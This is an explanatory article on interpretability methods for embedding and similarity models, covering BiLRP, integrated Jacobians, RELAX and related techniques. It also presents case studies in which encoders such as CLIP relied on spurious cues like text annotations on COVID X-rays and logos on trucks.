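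As with ordinary LRP, conservation doesn't determine which value to use, since every row adds up to 21. In a test on a similarity model with known explanations, Eberle and colleagues got the best match with a small value above zero. For VGG-16, the image classifier with five blocks of layers, they used 0.5 in the early layers and gradually reduced it to zero in the last ones. They prove that BiLRP conserves the similarity exactly if the network has no biases. VGG-16 has biases, so conservation is only approximate for it.

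The image similarity uses the last block of VGG-16, which turns an image of 128 by 128 pixels into 8,192 numbers. Applying BiLRP directly would take 16,384 passes for each pair of images. An added layer projects these numbers at random onto 100 dimensions, which reduces the number of passes to 200. Random projections preserve dot products only approximately, so BiLRP explains a slightly different similarity from the original.

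### Drawing the connections

Two images of 128 by 128 pixels have about 268 million pixel pairs. Eberle and colleagues add up the relevance within patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 patch pairs. They then draw lines between the two images, red for positive relevance and blue for negative, and make the lines more opaque for stronger relevance.

Pooling keeps the total relevance unchanged, but positive and negative values within a pair of patches can cancel out. If a copyright tag is smaller than a patch, its relevance also merges with that of its surroundings.

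The procedure then loses more information by rescaling the values for each pair of images, which makes a weak similarity look as bold as a strong one. Next, it removes values within a threshold of zero, shrinks the others by that threshold, and caps the largest. After these steps, the lines no longer add up to the similarity. Eberle and colleagues set the lower threshold mainly to save computation, and Kauffmann and colleagues also leave out values near zero when they draw BiLRP explanations.

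For ordinary photographs, the opacity of a line is the square of its remaining strength, so a line at a tenth of the maximum strength has an opacity of 1 percent. A hundred such lines would represent ten times as much relevance as a single line at full strength, but they would be almost invisible. This kind of drawing suits compact cues such as tags, but it could hide a strategy like that of the anomaly detector D2Neighbors, which relied on faint noise across the whole image.

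### Choosing a similarity model with few labels

Explanations can help researchers choose which layer of a network to use for a new task. When Eberle and colleagues compared photographs of faces, similarity in VGG-16's last block depended on a few features such as the eyes or nose, while similarity in the third block drew on more of the face. They suspected that the last block had discarded details needed to tell people apart. Simple classifiers tested on a dataset of 605 people supported this, with 62 percent accuracy using the third block and 19 percent using the last.

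The explanations were less useful for judging the size of the effect. For illustrations from old astronomy textbooks, the last block also matched just a few lines, but accuracy fell only from 98 to 96 percent.

Finding which numerical tables recur in the same textbooks is a harder problem. Historians want to know this so that they can trace how mathematical knowledge spread. The collection contains 359 editions printed between 1472 and 1650, and about 10,000 of its roughly 76,000 pages have numerical tables. These pages form about 50 million pairs, and labelling even one pair means comparing two tables number by number.

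Eberle and colleagues therefore designed a network that needs labels only for single digits. They trained its first part to locate the digits 0 to 9, using a few hundred labelled digits and a similar number of examples from pages without tables. They set the rest by hand to combine neighbouring digits into bigrams (two-digit sequences). It takes the smaller of the two digits' activations, so "25" registers only where a 2 has a 5 to its right. It then adds up the activations for each of the 100 possible bigrams over the page, and these 100 totals are the embedding. The network can detect "25" even if no training page contains it.

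Eberle and colleagues checked the bigram network by applying BiLRP to one pair of tables that they already knew to be similar. The network matched identical numbers across the two tables, even when they were in different positions. A similarity model built on VGG-16 didn't distinguish between digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. They concluded from this pair that the bigram network was clearly better for the task.

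One pair is enough to expose VGG-16's reliance on borders, which are irrelevant when comparing numbers, but it can't show that the bigram network also works on faint print or crowded pages. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues later compared the network's bigram totals with fully annotated pages in *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023). The correlation averaged 0.84 on pages with few digits and 0.93 on pages with many. Bigrams were also better than single-digit counts or VGG-16 at finding identical tables. These results supported the early conclusion, but obtaining them required more labels.

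The totals also ignore order, a limitation that BiLRP would not readily reveal. Two tables with the same numbers in a different arrangement have the same embedding, and the explanation would match every digit correctly even if the tables meant different things.

Clustering the embeddings showed that the variety of large tables dropped between 1540 and 1560. The researchers traced this mainly to repeated editions of works by Oronce Finé, the French royal mathematician. The study's final version appeared as *Historical insights at scale* (2024).

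### BiLRP for text

Most text encoders are transformers, whose attention layers mix information between words using weights computed from the words themselves. Attention layers break conservation, and so do normalization layers, which rescale activations. *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models* (Vasileiou and Eberle, 2024) therefore treats the attention weights and the rescaling factor as constants during the backward pass. This restores conservation except for what the biases absorb. However, the explanation then includes the content each word contributed to the embedding but not the word's effect on the attention weights.

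With 768 entries in the embedding, a pair of sentences needs 1,536 LRP passes, which took about two minutes on one graphics card. The passes for a sentence don't depend on what it is compared with, so researchers can store and reuse them. Comparing 1,000 sentences with one another therefore requires passes for each sentence, not for each of the 499,500 pairs.

Vasileiou and Eberle explained the similarity of all 1,379 sentence pairs in the test set of a standard benchmark and added up the relevance by part of speech. One model averaged the word vectors of BERT, a widely used language model, without further training on similarity. The most relevant match in this model was between the markers that end each sentence, which carry no meaning, and its scores correlated with human judgments at 0.47. In SBERT, a version of BERT trained to compare sentences, those markers mattered much less and the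 correlation with human judgments was 0.85.

The markers may not cause that difference. Every sentence has one, and if the markers add about the same amount to every similarity, they do not change which sentences rank as most alike.

### Integrated Jacobians

Another approach extends integrated gradients to pairs. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, developed it for models that run two texts through the same encoder. The method starts from two reference inputs, r for input a and s for input b, and moves from each reference to the actual input in small steps. At each step it computes the slope of every embedding entry with respect to every feature, a table called a Jacobian. Averaging over the steps gives the integrated Jacobians J^a and J^b, and the relevance of a pair is

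A_ij = (a_i − r_i) · (Σ_k J^a_ki · J^b_kj) · (b_j − s_j)

In a network without biases, the slopes stay constant along a path that starts from all-zero references, so the method gives the same result as Hessian × Product.

For other references, the pairs add up not to the similarity f(a, b) but to

f(a, b) − f(r, b) − f(a, s) + f(r, s)

In the linear example, if both references are (1, 0), this expression is 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. The method assigns 4 to the second feature of x paired with the first feature of x′ and leaves the other 5 units of similarity unexplained.

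Möller and colleagues used a reference text made only of padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. They subtracted its embedding from every embedding, so that the reference's own embedding became zero. This changes the similarities (from 9 to 4 in the linear example), so they had to fine-tune the encoder again. They also replaced cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings, with the plain dot product.

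They describe the loss in accuracy as modest. For their best encoder, the correlation between cosine similarity and human judgments fell from 0.876 to 0.859. But the exact explanations apply to the adjusted model's dot product, whose correlation with human judgments was only 0.826. *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (2024), by the same three researchers, avoids retraining by assuming that the reference terms are close to zero. Using this version, they found that the encoders mostly ignore negation.

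In the 2023 study, explaining one encoder's similarity in terms of earlier layers took more steps. For the ninth layer, 50 steps were enough for an average error of 0.005. The seventh layer needed 1,000 steps for an error of 0.002, and in still earlier layers the error had not begun to converge after 2,500. If each Jacobian takes one backward pass per embedding entry, 50 steps with 768 entries require 76,800 passes for a pair of sentences, although each pass covers only the last few layers.

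Möller and colleagues also tested how well the strongest word pairs summarise a similarity. The top 5 percent of pairs added up to 77 percent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, because large positive and negative values cancelled to different degrees. At least 78 percent of the pairs were needed to bring that deviation below 5 points. A drawing that shows only the strongest connections can therefore give a poor idea of why the total is high or low.

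### Captions and images

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and learns to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) extended integrated Jacobians to such models. The extended method assigns a relevance to each pair of a word and an image patch, so a user can select a word and see which patches match it.

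The method uses a black image and a caption made of padding as references, and assumes that they have almost no similarity to anything. CLIP's training doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards a matching caption for scoring higher than the others, and adding the same amount to every score would make no difference to the training.

Moeller and colleagues checked the results on photographs in which annotators had drawn boxes around objects. For a typical object in OpenAI's model, 72 percent of the positive relevance for its name fell inside the box, compared with 39 percent for the best rival method they tested. With their own method, the figure for an open version of CLIP was only 49 percent, but it rose to 71 percent after further training on similar photographs. Since the explanation method was the same both times, the increase must have come from a change in the model.

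Negative relevance is harder to interpret. In photographs with two named objects, the relevance between a name and its own object was positive in 97 percent of cases, while the relevance between a name and the other object was negative in 66 percent. Moeller and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP penalises mismatches, though a third of the mismatches did not count against the similarity. Many of these involved objects that often appear together, such as those in bathrooms or on baseball fields.

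In *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, Murali Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) treat negative values as unreliable and set them to zero. They used the method to model an experiment in which people who heard "the boy will eat" looked at a cake before anyone mentioned it. All four CLIP models they tested showed the same preference across 18 pictures, and discarding negative values gave the best results. This suggests that positive relevance carries useful information about the pictures. But people and CLIP may select the cake in different ways, so a match with human gaze doesn't show that the explanation accurately reflects how the model works.

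### Masking parts of the inputs

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that relevance between words and patches is not enough to explain similarity. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random parts of the image and caption and records how the similarity changes. It then fits a formula with a constant, a term for each visible word or patch, and a term for each visible pair, including pairs within the image and within the caption. The terms for single words and patches can capture what integrated Jacobians leave out when the reference inputs are not neutral. The terms for pairs within the image can show that two patches matter only together.

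This takes a lot of computation, but the two encoders work independently, so every masked image can be compared with every masked caption. For example, 1,024 masked images and 2,048 masked captions give about 2 million similarities, the number Baniecki and colleagues used.

They tested the methods on composites of several photographs, with a caption naming the objects. The score is the share of relevance that has the right sign for each word and patch, and chance is 0.25:

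| | One object | Four objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP, a heatmap method | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, best version | 0.83 | 0.86 |

With four objects, the ordinary heatmaps were barely better than chance, which is strong evidence that explaining similarity requires pairs of features. Integrated Jacobians did best in this test. FIxLIP was better at predicting how similarity changes when parts of the inputs are hidden, but its formula is fitted to make that prediction.

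Two 2026 papers continue in this direction. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* applies FIxLIP to an encoder for medical images and text, using a grammatical analysis of the text. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* tests explanations on newer encoders, including one with 2 billion parameters on which MaskCLIP, an existing method, produced uninterpretable results.

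The three main approaches make different demands:

| Method | Main assumption | Computation for one pair of inputs | Usual unit of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLRP | A suitable propagation rule for each layer | One LRP pass per embedding entry for each input | Pixels, pooled into patches, or words |
| Integrated Jacobians | Neutral reference inputs | One Jacobian per step for each input | Positions in a late layer |
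| FIxLIP | A neutral way to hide parts of an input | Thousands of masked inputs | Patches and words |

FIxLIP needs only the model's outputs, while the other two need access to its internal layers. Moeller and colleagues usually trace similarity back only to the second-last layer, and by that layer a transformer has mixed information between patches many times. This matters when looking for spurious cues, because relevance at a patch on a horse could partly reflect a copyright tag elsewhere in the photograph. Tracing it to the tag would require going back to the pixels.

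## How can a single embedding be explained without a label?

An engineer may want to know which parts of an X-ray influenced its embedding when there is no second image to compare it with. The model produces no class score to explain, and the embedding's entries have no known meaning.

Explaining the entries one at a time also makes the answer depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. The toy network from the horse example turns a photo with a tag of 2 and a mane of 1 into the embedding (5, 2). The tag accounts for 4 of the 5 units in the first entry, so it seems to be mostly about the tag. If we rotate all embeddings by 45 degrees, the first entry becomes (h₁ + h₂)/√2. All lengths and dot products stay the same, so an image search would return the same results. But the tag now contributes 1.4 to the first entry, and the mane contributes 3.5.

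### A dot product with a fixed copy

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, get around this by explaining the embedding as a whole. They compute the embedding f(x) once, hold it fixed, and define

g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

where x̃ is an input that can vary. Since g returns a single number, standard attribution methods can explain its value at x̃ = x. Crabbé and van der Schaar call the result label-free feature importance.

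The attribution method has to be linear, which means that its scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of its scores for each output. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both qualify. For the horse photo, g is 5h₁ + 2h₂, and integrated gradients from an all-zero reference give:

| | Tag | Mane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| h₂ | −2 | 4 | 2 |
| g = 5h₁ + 2h₂ | 16 | 13 | 29 |

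Larger entries contribute more, and entries of zero contribute nothing. Because of linearity, a single run on g replaces a separate run for each entry.

The total of 29 is the squared length of the embedding, 5² + 2². This follows from completeness, a property of both integrated gradients and Shapley values, which means that the scores add up to the output at the input minus a constant baseline. At the input, g is the dot product of the embedding with itself, so the scores add up to ‖f(x)‖² minus the baseline. For integrated gradients, the baseline is the value of g at the reference point. It is zero here because an all-zero photo has an all-zero embedding. If the reference is instead the same photo without the tag, whose embedding is (1, 4), the baseline is 5×1 + 2×4 = 13 and the tag gets the remaining 16.

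This result also holds for networks with biases, where BiLRP conserves the similarity only approximately. Rotating the embeddings doesn't change the scores, because it doesn't change any dot product.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used these scores to compare four encoders trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Three came from autoencoders, one trained to reconstruct digits, one to remove noise and one to fill in missing parts. The fourth came from a classifier. The average correlation between two encoders' heatmaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.44, depending on the pair. The encoders therefore relied on partly different pixels, although some of the disagreement could come from random differences in training rather than the tasks.

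### Entries that are supposed to have a meaning

The dot product combines all the entries into one number, which would lose information if each entry had a clear meaning. Researchers have tried to build encoders with such entries using disentangled variational autoencoders (VAEs). Their training encourages each entry, or latent unit, to track a single source of variation, such as the position or size of a shape. A setting called β controls how strong this encouragement is.

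Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of these models on MNIST and another 120 on dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, with β at 1, 5 or 10. They made a heatmap for each unit and measured how strongly the heatmaps correlated with each other. If disentanglement assigned units to separate parts of the image, this correlation should fall as β rises. It fell slightly on MNIST (its rank correlation with β was −0.15) but rose on dSprites (0.43).

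Even the models with the least overlap had heatmaps that were hard to interpret. For example, one unit responded to one digit but not to a similar one, and another highlighted the interior of one square but only the edges of a second.

This is probably because different properties can depend on the same pixels. The edges of a square reveal both its size and its position, so a unit for size and a unit for position can have nearly identical heatmaps. The units could still have distinct meanings, but a heatmap shows only where the information is, not what the unit computes from it. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that blending the units loses no interpretable information, at least for these models.

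### Influential training examples

Another kind of explanation uses training examples instead of features. For classifiers, influence functions estimate how retraining the model without one training example would change the loss (the error that training minimises) on a test input. Crabbé and van der Schaar adapt this to unlabelled data by using an unsupervised loss, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

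Reconstruction uses both an encoder and a decoder, but developers usually discard the decoder after training. A training example might affect the reconstruction error mostly through the decoder, which has no effect on the embedding. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore count only the part of the change in error that comes from the encoder's parameters. If removing an example would raise the error by 0.10, with 0.08 due to changes in the decoder and 0.02 due to changes in the encoder, the example's importance is 0.02. The decoder still influences this number, because the error depends on the decoder's output.

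They found no obvious way to extend this to contrastive training, where the loss depends on pairs of inputs. SimCLR, for example, trains an encoder to produce similar embeddings for two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar embeddings for different images.

For such encoders, Crabbé and van der Schaar use methods that need only the embeddings. One lists the training examples whose embeddings are nearest to the test image's. Another, SimplEx, rebuilds the test image's embedding as a weighted average of training embeddings. For example, it can rebuild (5, 2) as two thirds of (6, 1) plus one third of (3, 4). Neither method estimates how the embedding would change if the encoder had not been trained on a given example. A near-duplicate of the test image would rank first even if the encoder would have produced the same embedding without it.

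*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2025) extends influence estimates to contrastive losses. Its method, KREPES, approximates the trained network by expressing each embedding as a weighted sum of the input's similarities to selected training examples, called landmarks. It then estimates how far the training objective shifts each landmark's weight. A landmark's influence on a new input is the size of that shift multiplied by the landmark's similarity to that input.

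On Adult, a dataset about people's incomes, the most influential landmark belonged to the same income class as the new record 87.2 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for the nearest neighbour. Influential landmarks also matched new records on gender and family relationship more than random landmarks did, by a wider margin than on education or occupation. For photographs of faces, the top landmark for a Southeast Asian person was an East Asian person 33 percent of the time.

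A shared class label doesn't prove influence, since any similar example is likely to have the same label. Zarvandi and colleagues also deleted the ten most influential landmarks from the examples available to a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the Adult dataset, the classifier's confidence fell by about 0.05 to 0.06, compared with at most 0.0003 for random deletions. But they didn't retrain the encoder, so this test doesn't show how the embeddings would have changed if it had been trained without those examples.

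### Hiding parts of the image

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, explain an embedding by hiding random parts of the image and measuring how far the embedding moves. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of cells that are randomly on or off. RELAX enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, multiplies the image by it and embeds the result. The importance of pixel (i, j) is

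R_ij = average over masks of s(h, h̄) · M_ij

where h is the original embedding, h̄ is the embedding of the masked image, and M_ij, between 0 and 1, is how visible the mask leaves the pixel. A pixel scores highly if the embedding stays similar whenever the pixel is visible.

The similarity s is the cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the embeddings. Doubling both features of the horse photo doubles its embedding to (10, 4). This raises the dot product with the original embedding from 29 to 58, but the cosine similarity stays at 1.

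In their experiments, Wickstrøm and colleagues divided each pixel's score by its total visibility, so the score is an average similarity. When the tag is visible, the toy photo's similarity is 1 with the mane visible and 0.93 with it hidden, an average of 0.96. When the mane is visible, the similarity is 1 with the tag visible and 0.59 with it hidden, an average of 0.79. The tag therefore matters more for keeping the embedding's direction.

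RELAX uses random masks, so its scores contain sampling error. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that N masks keep a pixel's error below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

The paper uses 3,000 masks and states that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99 percent probability. However, its formula gives a bound of 0.03 for 3,000 masks, and a bound of 0.01 would require about 26,500.

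RELAX also reports an uncertainty for each pixel, based on how much the similarity varies across the masks that show it. In the toy photo, the mane's score is more uncertain than the tag's because the mane's similarities, 1 and 0.59, are further apart. They differ because the tag is visible in one mask and hidden in the other, so using more masks would not reduce the spread.

In a photo of two birds, the foreground bird had high importance and low uncertainty for all three encoders tested. The background bird was also important for an encoder trained with labels and for one trained with SwAV, a label-free method based on clustering, but it had little importance for SimCLR. Wickstrøm and colleagues then removed pixels whose uncertainty was above a threshold, which removed the background bird entirely from one of these explanations.

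Thirteen people also chose the best of several heatmaps for each of 10 images. RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, its filtered version got 29, and three gradient-based methods got 21 between them. Some participants said they preferred heatmaps that covered whole objects to ones that followed edges. Covering whole objects is a poor criterion for finding spurious strategies, because if a model relies on a copyright tag in horse photos, an accurate heatmap would highlight the tag and not the horse.

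Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, criticise RELAX for measuring uncertainty in a pixel's score rather than in whether the pixel is important. If any score above 2 counts as important, a pixel with a score of 5.6 ± 1.2 is clearly important, even though its exact score is uncertain. Their method runs RELAX ten times and, in each run, marks the pixels that score above the image's average. A pixel's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in which it is marked, so uncertainty is highest when the pixel is marked in half the runs.

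However, the final formula also weights each mark by the pixel's score relative to the highest score in the image. A pixel marked in all ten runs but with half the highest score therefore gets p = 0.5 and the maximum uncertainty. This partly brings back the problem the method was meant to solve.

REPEAT gave satellite images higher uncertainty than everyday photographs, as desired for unfamiliar data, and separated the two with an AUC of at least 0.94. RELAX gave the satellite images lower uncertainty, resulting in an AUC of 0.

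Embedding thousands of masked copies of each image is slow, so Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, train a second network to produce the heatmap directly, leaving the encoder unchanged. They report that in one photo of animals, the heatmap for an encoder trained with labels focused on the ears and face of one animal. The heatmap for DINO, another label-free training method, covered all the animals, and the heatmaps for SwAV and SimCLR included some of the background.

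The original version could mark pixels only as important or unimportant. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a version that ranks them. During training, they keep only the k highest-ranked pixels, with k chosen at random, and adjust the ranking so that the encoder's output stays close to its output for the full image. This training objective is essentially a common masking test of explanations, so doing well on that test is not independent evidence that the ranking is right.

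### Comparing with chosen groups

Label-free importance and RELAX compare an image only with itself. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, let the user choose a group of examples, called the corpus, and a contrasting group, called the foil. The scalar to explain is

average cosine similarity to the corpus − average cosine similarity to the foil

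This equals the dot product of the direction of the input's embedding with a fixed vector that points towards the corpus and away from the foil. A feature gets a high score if it moves the embedding in that direction.

With CLIP, the groups can be captions. For a photo of a mountain with clouds, explaining the image's similarity to itself gave a heatmap with positive and negative regions scattered over both the mountain and the clouds. Comparing the caption "This is a photo of a mountain" with "This is a photo of a cloud" highlighted the mountain, and swapping the captions highlighted the clouds.

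Lin and colleagues also compared altered images with their originals, with SimCLR as the encoder and random images as the foil. When they cut the piping out of a picture of a French horn, a classifier built on the embeddings misclassified the picture, and the heatmap highlighted only the musician's face. For a picture of a parachute, the heatmaps of correctly classified versions included the parachutist, a cue that is useful only when parachutes appear with people.

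All three scalars apply to the toy horse photo. For the third, let the corpus be an untagged horse with a mane of 2, and the foil a car with a tag of 1. Shapley values, with hidden features set to zero and an all-zero embedding given a similarity of zero, are:

| Scalar | Question | Tag | Mane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with its own embedding | What gives the embedding its size and direction? | 18 | 11 | 29 |
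| Cosine similarity to its own embedding | What keeps its direction stable? | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Similarity to the horse minus similarity to the car | What makes it resemble the horse more than the car? | −0.93 | 0.59 | −0.34 |

(The numbers in the first row differ from the earlier 16 and 13 because Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the total differently.) The first two rows show that the tag matters more than the mane, but only the third shows that the tag makes this horse resemble a tagged car. An engineer could discover this without suspecting the tag, but only by choosing groups that differ in the tag.

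Lin and colleagues point out that their method can't explain resemblance to a corpus that the encoder has learned nothing about. Even then, the method would produce a heatmap, so they suggest first checking whether the embeddings contain information about the corpus.

### Maps that have no encoder

All of these scalars require embedding new or altered inputs. Standard t-SNE, which biologists often use to display cells on a two-dimensional map, can't do this because it positions all the points together and has no encoder. In *MEDALLION*, Jung, He and colleagues (2026) train a network to reproduce the map positions and apply integrated gradients to each coordinate. In one version they also train a decoder to recover the original data, but they explain only the encoder, because the explanation would otherwise also reflect how well the decoder works.

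On a map of immune cells from a melanoma study, the highest-scoring genes for B cells included the known markers CD79B and MS4A1. Known markers also scored highly for natural killer cells, although these cells did not form a distinct region on the map. In mouse brain data, the decoder recovered astrocytes poorly, and their top ten genes included no consistent markers.

Jung and colleagues score each gene by adding the absolute values of its contributions to the two coordinates. The scores therefore depend again on the orientation of the axes, which is arbitrary in a t-SNE map. Suppose one gene contributes (1, 0) and another (0.8, 0.8). Their scores are 1 and 1.6, but rotating the map by 45 degrees changes them to 1.4 and 1.1, which reverses the ranking.

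Jung and colleagues also acknowledge that the network could reproduce the map perfectly while using different genes from t-SNE. Because many genes vary together, the network could rely on a known marker where t-SNE relied on other genes that rise and fall with that marker.

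## What spurious strategies were found in representation models?

Kauffmann and colleagues examined four image encoders with BiLRP, which divides the similarity of two embeddings among pairs of image patches. In all four, they found images that the encoder treated as similar for the wrong reasons, such as a shared logo. They also built classifiers on the embeddings. BiLRP can show that an encoder matches two images by a logo, but finding out whether this does any harm requires a downstream model, such as a classifier.

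### Annotations on chest X-rays

PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used it to simulate the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when few X-rays of the disease existed. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken at one hospital before the pandemic, with 535 from a GitHub collection that drew on many sources. Of the GitHub images, 342 came from patients with COVID-19 and 193 did not.

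For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, BiLRP attributed much of the similarity to text-like annotations in both images. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, traces this reliance on text to CLIP itself.

The next step was a support vector machine, trained on the embeddings to detect COVID-19. Its output can be written as

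f(x) = Σ αᵢ · ⟨Φ(x), Φ(xᵢ)⟩ + θ

where Φ(x) is the embedding of X-ray x, the sum runs over the training images xᵢ, and αᵢ and θ are learned constants. The output is therefore a weighted sum of the same similarities that BiLRP explains. If an annotation makes an X-ray more similar to the COVID-positive training images, it also raises the classifier's COVID score.

The classifier scored 88.6 percent on the test set. This is a balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative images. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

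| Test images | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-positive, all from GitHub | 70 | 64 |
| COVID-negative, from NIH | 45 | 45 |
| COVID-negative, from GitHub | 25 | 15 |

The classifier wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives (40 percent). With so few images, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 23 to 59 percent, and it would be wider if several images came from the same patient. Even so, chance is a poor explanation for the difference from the other source, where the classifier made no errors in 45 images.

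The overall score of 88.6 percent is also only 6.5 points higher than a rule that ignores the disease would get. Calling every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would classify all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 82.1 percent. On the GitHub images alone, this rule would score 50 percent, while the real classifier scored 75.2 percent, so it had learned more than the source of the images.

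It is harder to show that text was the cause. All the positive training images came from GitHub, and 2,552 of the 2,720 negative ones came from NIH, so any difference between the two sources would have helped the classifier, including contrast or cropping. Kauffmann and colleagues also ran LRP on the classifier, and the heatmaps again highlighted annotations, mostly in the upper right corner for negative images. The GitHub negatives had different annotations from the NIH negatives, which would explain why the classifier often mistook them for positives. Confirming that the classifier relied on annotations would require erasing them and running it again.

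*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) mentions a study of COVID classifiers in which covering the lungs in the images had no effect on the accuracy of some networks pretrained on ordinary photographs.

Anyone who knew where each X-ray came from could have found the false alarms by comparing accuracy across the two sources. BiLRP identified a specific feature without needing the source or diagnosis of each image. But the published examples are only a handful of image pairs, so they don't show how much of PubMedCLIP's similarity generally comes from text.

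### A logo on garbage trucks

The truck experiment did include the missing test. Kauffmann and colleagues compared three general-purpose encoders, the original CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, on the eight kinds of truck in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. SimCLR and Barlow Twins both learn from altered copies of images but differ in how they prevent all images from getting the same embedding. The baseline was a network trained with ImageNet's labels, and all four networks had the same architecture.

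For two pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP's similarity came partly from a text logo in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues then inserted a similar logo into all 400 test photographs:

| Classifier built on | Accuracy, original photos (%) | Accuracy, logo on every photo (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 |
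| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 |

(The supplement's running text gives somewhat higher starting accuracies, such as 86.6 percent for CLIP, but ranks the models in the same order.)

CLIP's loss in accuracy amounts to only 18 photographs, but the errors were of the expected kind. With the logo added, 43 of the CLIP classifier's 78 mistakes (55.1 percent) were other vehicles labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15 percent for the other models. As with the copyright tag on the horse photographs, attribution suggested a cue and editing the images confirmed it.

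Kauffmann and colleagues then tried to repair the encoder, so that every classifier built on it would benefit. The early layers of such a network produce feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly a certain pattern occurs at each place in the image. In one early layer they removed the maps that responded most strongly to text:

| Maps removed | Accuracy, original photos (%) | Accuracy, logo on every photo (%) |
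|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing a single map recovered 13 of the 18 lost photographs, and removing five recovered all of them. Removing ten gave almost the same results as removing five, so the exact number hardly matters within that range. With 20 removed, the logo still made no difference, but accuracy fell on all photographs, presumably because some of those maps also recorded useful edges and shapes.

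The table also shows that removing the text-responsive maps left CLIP's accuracy on the original photographs unchanged. This casts doubt on the claim in the paper's supplement that the logo partly explains that high accuracy. At most, CLIP used the logo in place of other features that worked equally well.

The repair might harm performance on tasks that depend on text, such as classifying shop fronts or road signs. The experiment covered only trucks and one style of logo.

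### People holding fish

In the third experiment, on ImageNet's 16 kinds of fish, BiLRP showed that all three unsupervised encoders matched photographs by the people in them and made little use of the fish. CLIP relied on faces, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on bodies. The network trained with labels relied mainly on the fish.

Photographs of some fish, such as coho salmon, often show an angler holding the fish, so the presence of a person is a clue to the species. To measure how much this mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues used an object detector to separate photographs with people from those without. They also reweighted the photographs with people so that the species anglers favour would not dominate the result.

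| Classifier built on | All photos (%) | With people (%) | Without people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Network trained with labels | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The main paper compares the first two columns and reports a harmful drop for SimCLR and Barlow Twins. But every model, including the one trained with labels, scored lower on both subsets than on the full test set. Simply dividing a test set in two can't lower the scores on both parts, so the change in the mix of fish must have lowered at least one of them.

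Comparing the last two columns is more informative. Barlow Twins was 5.5 points less accurate when people were present, as one would expect if they were a harmful cue. SimCLR was equally accurate with and without people, and CLIP was slightly more accurate with them, even though its heatmaps highlighted faces. Accuracy alone therefore supports the claim that people are a harmful cue for only one of the three encoders.

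The types of error provide some further support. On photographs with people, SimCLR and Barlow Twins chose one of the six fish that most often appear with people in more than 70 percent of their mistakes, compared with 55.4 percent for the network trained with labels. Several of these fish look alike, which would explain why even that network confused them so often, but not the gap between the networks. SimCLR may therefore have used people as a cue and lost accuracy on the photographs without them for other reasons.

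No experiment added an angler to a picture of a goldfish, which would have been the equivalent of adding a logo to a picture of a minivan. Photographs with people differ from the others in many ways, such as whether the fish is in the water, and any of these differences could affect accuracy.

### The training objective and the training data

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that spurious strategies in unsupervised models "arise less from the data" than from the models and learning algorithms. Their main evidence from encoders is that different training methods led to different strategies. CLIP matched the logo, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins didn't. CLIP also matched faces, while the other two matched bodies.

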